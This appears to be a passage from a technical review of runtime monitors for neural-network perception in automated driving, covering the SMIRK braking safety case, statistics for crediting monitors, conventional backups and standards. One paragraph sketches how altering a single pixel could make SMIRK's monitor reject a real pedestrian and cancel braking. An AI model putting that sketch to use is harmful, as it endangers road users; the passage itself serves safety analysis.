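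Others treat manipulation as a separate problem. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) lists errors on familiar inputs, errors on unfamiliar inputs and adversarial attacks as three distinct safety concerns, and finds that no single monitor covers all the risks. On this view, few-pixel attacks should be addressed by controlling who can alter the camera's data, and they are weak evidence of how often the car will fail without an attacker.

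For few-pixel changes, the evidence favours the security view. The CornerSearch attack had to change more pixels on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, yet random hot pixels did far more damage on MNIST. The studies used different networks, but the reversal suggests that the number of pixels an attacker needs poorly predicts the harm from accidental defects. The case that fragility to attack warns of accidental errors is stronger for noise across the whole image, where Ford and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the same networks.

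A network that resists attacks still needs to be tested in bad conditions. Adversarial training improved average accuracy across the image corruptions that Ford and colleagues tried, but reduced accuracy in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 55% of images correctly, compared with about 85% for the ordinary network.

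## How much assurance credit a defeatable monitor can earn

A monitor may still catch enough errors to be worth installing even if fog or a few well-chosen pixels can defeat it. But to claim assurance credit for it, a safety case needs evidence of how much the monitor reduces the system's failure rate. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one of the few such cases published in full, for a pedestrian braking system with an autoencoder monitor.

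### A monitor that can stop a car from braking

SMIRK brakes when the car is about to hit a pedestrian and leaves the rest of the driving to a human. It exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Its operational design domain is deliberately easy: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

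SMIRK acts when radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds. It sends the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 network trained to find pedestrians. If the network finds one, the autoencoder examines the part of the image inside the network's bounding box. A few hand-written rules then reject physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If every check passes, SMIRK applies full braking.

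Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, both of which could be fatal. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something harmless, which they call ghost braking, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract that.

SMIRK's monitor can earn assurance credit only against ghost braking, not against missed pedestrians, because it runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian. Its requirement is to "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data", and when it rejects an image the car does not brake. A false alarm about a real pedestrian therefore cancels the braking, whereas in many other designs a rejection makes the car more cautious and a false alarm is mostly a nuisance.

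### What the safety case measured

The developers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 pieces of evidence for a machine-learning component. A separate team ran the final tests on 208,884 simulated images not used in training. The table shows the main results, with the limits the developers had set.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
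| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

Without the monitor, SMIRK fails its own requirement on false detections, so the safety case depends on the monitor. The monitor rejected every geometric shape that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. Most of the remaining false detections were badly drawn boxes around distant children, for whom braking would have been right.

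The monitor also caused a large increase in missed pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections and discarded 2,762 correct ones. Of those correct detections, 2,546 (92%) were of the same simulated man, a construction worker. The training images contained two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes. The worker was unlike the training data, so the monitor rejected him as an OOD detector is meant to, even though the pedestrian detector had correctly detected him.

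The limit for consecutive frames also differs between the written requirement and the results. The requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to have more than one frame with a missed pedestrian, while the results allow 3%. With the monitor, the figure for SMIRK is 2.3%, which meets the limit in the results but not the one in the requirement. The detector alone, at 0.13%, meets both.

The evidence that the system avoids ghost braking is narrow. The simulator supplied five kinds of harmless object: spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes contain only scripted objects, so the system was never tested on the variety found at a real roadside. They also switch the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians.

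An earlier version gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a single wrong object hardly changed the average error. The final version gives the autoencoder only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a fixed size.

The developers gave security a low priority and left adversarial attacks for later research because they worked to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard that excludes attacks. Borg and colleagues did not test such attacks, but a rough calculation suggests that changing one pixel might be enough to make the monitor reject a real pedestrian. A pedestrian 60 metres away is about 25 pixels tall in SMIRK's camera image, so the detector's box might contain 250 pixels. The monitor rejects the box if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the autoencoder fails to reproduce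 the change, turning one of the 250 pixels from black to white could add 1/250, or 0.004, to the error. SMIRK never reconsiders an object that it has rejected, so a single altered frame could cancel the braking for good.

### From a miss rate to a failure probability

The basic calculation of credit is a multiplication:

probability of an undetected failure = probability that the network fails × probability that the monitor misses the failure

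The second factor is the miss rate among the network's failures, which may differ a lot from the miss rate among unfamiliar images. Suppose the network fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the monitor misses 5% of these failures. Undetected failures occur on 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 of inputs, or 5 in 100,000. The monitor could earn credit in the safety case for making undetected failures 20 times rarer.

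Now suppose that a tenth of the failures have a cause that also affects the monitor, such as glare that hides a pedestrian from both, and that the monitor misses 90% of these. The overall miss rate becomes

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135

and undetected failures rise to 13.5 in 100,000. The credit has shrunk from a factor of 20 to a factor of 7.4. Two thirds of the undetected failures now come from the shared cause. Even if the developers perfected the monitor for all other failures, 9 in 100,000 would still get through.

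A monitor and the network it checks are likely to fail from the same cause when both use the same image, and more likely still when the monitor computes its score from the network's own features. SMIRK's autoencoder is a separate network, but it was trained on the same simulated figures as the detector and receives only the region that the detector selects.

In the extreme case, an adaptive attacker chooses an image on which the network fails and the monitor misses the failure, so both probabilities in the formula are close to one for that image. An average over ordinary images does not measure how often this will happen.

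### How many failures a monitor has to catch

Engineers who claim a low miss rate for a monitor have to demonstrate it. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n independent failures in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below m, the engineers need the monitor to catch all n failures, with n large enough that this chance is at most 5%.

| Miss rate to demonstrate | Failures to catch without a miss | Inputs needed if 1 in 1,000 is a failure |
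|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 3 billion |

Showing that a monitor misses at most one failure in a million would take testing it on about three million failures with no misses, or about 4.7 million with one miss. Frames from one video don't count as independent trials, because a monitor that catches a failure in one frame will probably catch it in the next.

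SMIRK's evidence looks much weaker when counted this way. About half of the 330 false detections within 80 metres were pyramids, and the monitor caught every pyramid. If these 165 or so images were independent, they would support a miss rate for pyramids below about 2%. But they came from at most 20 simulated crossings, and 20 successes support only a miss rate below 14%.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem for whole systems in the 2025 edition of their report on dependability. After n hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50%. Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in a billion hours would therefore take around a billion hours of testing, or more than 110,000 years. The tests must also be a random sample of real operating conditions, and someone must judge every result correctly.

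Aircraft makers meet such targets because they also understand the design well enough to be confident that it contains few or no faults. With such strong prior confidence, n hours without a failure can justify predicting another 10n without one. They can then start with a small fleet and use each year's experience to support the next year's operation.

A few-pixel change matters even if no attacker ever uses it, because one image that defeats a monitor proves that the monitor has a fault. Unless the engineers can show that such an image will never occur in operation, they can't argue that the monitor is probably free of faults and must rely on statistical evidence, which is slow to gather. The argument that a monitor is probably fault-free was already weak for learned monitors, because nobody understands the network's workings in enough detail to make it.

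### Counting the wrong predictions a monitor stops

Most published results for OOD detectors don't provide the miss rate the formula needs, because they measure how well a detector recognizes unfamiliar images. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should instead measure how many of the network's wrong predictions a monitor rejects and how many correct ones it accepts. The paper calls this out-of-model-scope detection.

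They tested the difference by simulating a perfect OOD detector. Because they already knew which images were unfamiliar, they could reject exactly those and count the network's errors among the rest. They used two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, nine for each of three familiar collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or adversarially altered.

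Even a perfect OOD detector misses some of a network's errors, because networks also mislabel familiar images. Suppose a network mislabels 5% of familiar images and, inevitably, every image of a new class. In a test with 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from new classes, the network makes 1,050 errors and a perfect detector catches 1,000, or 95%. On a road with 10 images from new classes for every 1,000 familiar ones, the network makes 60 errors and the same detector catches 10, or 17%. A laboratory test with many unfamiliar images can therefore greatly overstate the credit a detector would earn in a car.

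A detector can also make the opposite mistake, rejecting unfamiliar images that the network classifies correctly. At one level of added brightness, a CIFAR-10 network still labelled 80% of images correctly, so a detector that rejected all the images as unfamiliar would discard four correct answers for every error it caught. SMIRK's construction worker is one such case. His rejection would count as a success in an OOD test, but Guérin and colleagues would count it as a mistake.

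The choice of measure also changed the ranking of six real monitors. The activation monitor from *Outside the Box* caught the largest share of the networks' errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at finding unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues improved a simple version of it by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified (127 of 50,000 for one CIFAR-10 network), because these images had stretched the monitor's boxes. Removing them raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision, the share of rejections that were justified, stayed at 68%.

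Their criterion also implies that if an altered photograph still shows a cat, a monitor should reject it only if the network now gives it a wrong label. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitors' thresholds, uses the same definition of a good monitor.

The criterion still has a sampling problem. The share of errors the monitor catches is an average over the errors in a test set, so engineers have to show that those errors resemble the ones the car will make.

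### Putting a conventional backup behind the monitor

Bloomfield and Rushby would not rest a strong safety claim on a learned monitor, however well it scored. They divide guarded systems into two classes, according to whether the guard depends on learned perception. If a drone must stay inside a fixed region of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check its position and override the autopilot, and engineers can assure that guard by established methods. A self-driving car's guard usually does depend on learned perception, because any check on the car's planned manoeuvres relies on a map built that way. If the map omits a pedestrian, the check will approve a manoeuvre that hits the pedestrian.

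They don't think that making perception more robust would solve this. A network is robust if small changes to an image leave its answer the same, but safety depends on whether the answer is accurate. A detector that labels a pedestrian a mailbox, and still does so after any small change to the pixels, is robust but dangerous. Methods for proving robustness, including those behind certified detectors, have also worked only on fairly simple systems, not on a self-driving car's object detector.

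The report compares eight designs. They differ in how many learned perception systems they use, whether conventional software checks planned actions against the map these systems produce, and whether they have a backup that works without machine learning, such as emergency braking triggered by radar.

| Learned perception | Check on planned actions | Conventional backup | Assurance for the whole system |
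|---|---|---|---|
| One system | None | None | None |
| One system | None | One | Strong, for hazards the backup covers |
| One system | Uses the same map | None | None |
| One system | Uses the same map | One | Strong, and the backup should act less often |
| Two systems with separate maps | Uses the second map | None | None |
| Two systems building one map | Uses that map | None | Weak |
| Two systems building one map | Uses that map | One | Strong, with some evidence that the backup will act less often |
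| Two systems building one map | Uses that map | Several, for different driving conditions | Strong, with milder interventions |

Strong assurance appears only in rows with a conventional backup. The learned layers are there to reduce how often the backup has to act. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of a car whose main system labels an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup, which detects only an obstruction, would brake hard at the last moment. A learned safety layer could detect the obstruction earlier and change lanes.

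Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement. A limitation system acts when the ordinary controls let the plant drift from normal operation, and a separate shutdown system guarantees safety if both fail. Stations have the limitation system partly because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

A defeatable monitor fits this role well. Suppose the main system of a car fails dangerously on one trip in 1,000, and a conventional backup catches these failures by braking hard. If a learned monitor catches 95% of them first, the backup acts on one trip in 20,000, or one in 7,400 with the shared cause from the earlier example. If an attacker defeats the monitor, the backup still brings the car to a hard stop. An error in the estimated miss rate therefore makes the ride less comfortable but doesn't endanger anyone.

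This works only for hazards the backup covers. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking systems help somewhat against rear-end collisions, but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A backup can also brake unnecessarily and get the car hit from behind. If it is too sensitive, the main system has to avoid safe manoeuvres that might trigger it.

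A second learned perception system helps less than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to demonstrate that independence and no strong reason to believe in it, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. The case for independence is even weaker for an OOD detector that works on the same camera image as the network than for a second system with its own sensors.

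Bloomfield and Rushby's later position paper calls for AI-based checkers that work differently from the systems they check and are demonstrably more reliable. SMIRK's monitor would not qualify, since it discarded far more pedestrians than the detector missed. The monitor in the arithmetic above would not qualify either, since it misses 5% of failures while the network fails on 0.1% of inputs. Yet that monitor makes undetected failures seven to twenty times rarer. The requirement makes sense for a checker that safety depends on, but it is stricter than necessary for one that only reduces the demands on a backup.

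### Predicting what the sensors should report

Jha and colleagues dismissed confidence monitors as easily defeated and proposed in 2020 to change how the car builds its map. An ordinary perception system starts with each new image and infers the objects that caused it. In predictive processing, their alternative, the car uses its existing map to predict what each sensor will report next, and the sensor returns only the difference from that prediction. The car makes a small correction to its map when the difference is small. A large difference, which they call a surprise, is a sign that something unexpected has happened in a sensor, the map or the world.

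The correction works much like a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. Suppose the map predicts that a van will be 40 metres away and a sensor measures 36. If the prediction has a variance of 1 and the sensor a variance of 3, the filter moves the estimate 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, of the way towards the sensor reading, which gives 39 metres. If the map's prediction were less certain, the estimate would move further towards the sensor reading.

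A second, slower level handles surprises. Jha and colleagues imagine a van on a motorway with a bicycle painted on its rear doors. As the car gets closer, the object detector changes its label from van to bicycle. This causes a surprise because the map had predicted a van. The second level can then use the rule that bicycles are not allowed on the motorway to keep the van label. It can also add unseen objects, such as a possible car hidden behind a truck, so that the planner leaves room for them.

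This design gives some protection against few-pixel changes. If a few altered pixels cause a pedestrian to be labeled a mailbox for one frame, the new label conflicts with the prediction, and the system can briefly ignore that camera. The same mechanism would have countered the flickering labels in the Uber crash, because a new label would not have erased the pedestrian's history. It gives less protection against a change present from the object's first frame, because the map then has no correct history to compare with the false label.

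The proposal rests on several things that the 2020 paper left untested:

- Small errors must mean that the map is right. If the sensors can't detect red cars, the map will contain none, the system will predict none and every prediction will seem to come true. Jha and colleagues suggest searching for such blind spots over a few million miles of simulated driving.
- Surprises must occur whenever they should. The authors call measuring this a critical next step and suggest injecting faults in simulation. The threshold for a surprise also involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as any other monitor's.
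- Different kinds of sensor must fail independently, which the paper treats as a plausible assumption.
- Someone has to decide whether the map should predict pixels, detected objects or something in between. The authors expect objects to work best but leave the choice to experiment.

A 2020 paper on the design reported that experimental evaluation was under way. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby still described assured perception, possibly based on predictive processing, as a longer-term challenge. In 2025 they judged that a two-level design of this kind could justify modest confidence, enough to support a claim that a backup would be needed less often, but not enough to replace it.

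### The case for partial credit

Giving a learned monitor no credit is also hard to defend. The number of failures needed to demonstrate a miss rate is inversely proportional to the rate, so a modest claim needs few. A monitor that catches 29 independent failures in a row has shown, at 95% confidence, that it misses at most one in ten, which earns it a factor of ten. Nobody has to understand the network or assume that it and the monitor fail independently, because the trials measure the miss rate on the network's actual failures. In the example with a shared cause, about six of every 59 failures would have that cause and the monitor would miss most of them, so the test would reveal the dependence that the simple multiplication leaves out.

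Reducing a failure rate of one in 1,000 by a factor of ten doesn't bring it to one in a billion, but not every system needs a rate that low. Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with failure rates of around one in 1,000 and modest assurance with one in a million, and note that the lower levels of established standards correspond to such rates. They describe a spectrum from no credit for AI components to full credit, and allow that readers who trust well-examined AI components may read "unassured" in their diagrams as "somewhat assured".

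A monitor could earn partial credit only if the failures in its trials were a fair sample of those in operation, which is hard to achieve when the network rarely fails. The credit would apply only under the tested conditions, and retraining the network would require new trials because it would produce new failures. Each hazard would need separate credit, because SMIRK's monitor made false detections about 14 times rarer but missed pedestrians about 18 times more common. The credit could not cover manipulation, because an attacker can choose images that defeat the monitor. The safety case would need a separate argument that nobody can alter the images, or that a conventional backup will cope if someone does.

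Under these conditions the two positions are fairly close. Both allow a learned monitor to support a modest claim, but not to carry a claim of one failure in a billion hours. They differ most over hazards that no conventional backup covers, such as a misread stop sign, where the learned monitor may be the only protection.

### What the standards ask for

Bloomfield and Rushby cite ASTM F3269-17, an industry practice for unmanned aircraft that endorses using conventionally engineered components to check complex functions during flight and step in when necessary. For commercial aircraft, regulators require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. If the same few pixels can defeat both a network and its monitor, the design would fit badly with that rule, because one altered image would be enough to make both fail. Borg and colleagues list the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) among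 the bodies working to extend conventional safety standards to machine learning.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes it as a companion to ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, the standard that SMIRK's developers used. Engineers first decide which parts of a system ISO 26262 still covers and which need the AI guidance instead.

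According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements for an AI component from sources that include the safety requirements the vehicle's designers have assigned to it, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses found in operation. A monitor can contribute to the last two by checking inputs against the definition and recording what it rejects. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) adds that ISO/PAS 8800 emphasizes managing unpredictable behaviour on OOD inputs and contains clauses on monitoring during operation. That paper promotes its own monitor as a way to satisfy those clauses, so a generous reading of them would help its case.

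None of these accounts gives a rule for how much credit a monitor earns. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains why ISO/PAS 8800 can't easily provide one. The specification assumes that engineers have already used the two older standards to divide the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each component. The paper argues that this has not happened for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and hand back control on request. Without a target for the perception system, nobody can say whether a monitor that catches 90% of that system's failures is good enough.

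Deliberate pixel changes fall under another standard. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, assigns performance limits and foreseeable misuse to ISO 21448, and threat analysis to the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. A safety team can therefore follow its own standard correctly, as SMIRK's did, without asking whether someone could defeat the monitor on purpose. The security team may ask, but it needs to know that a rejected image cancels the braking, which is documented in the safety case.
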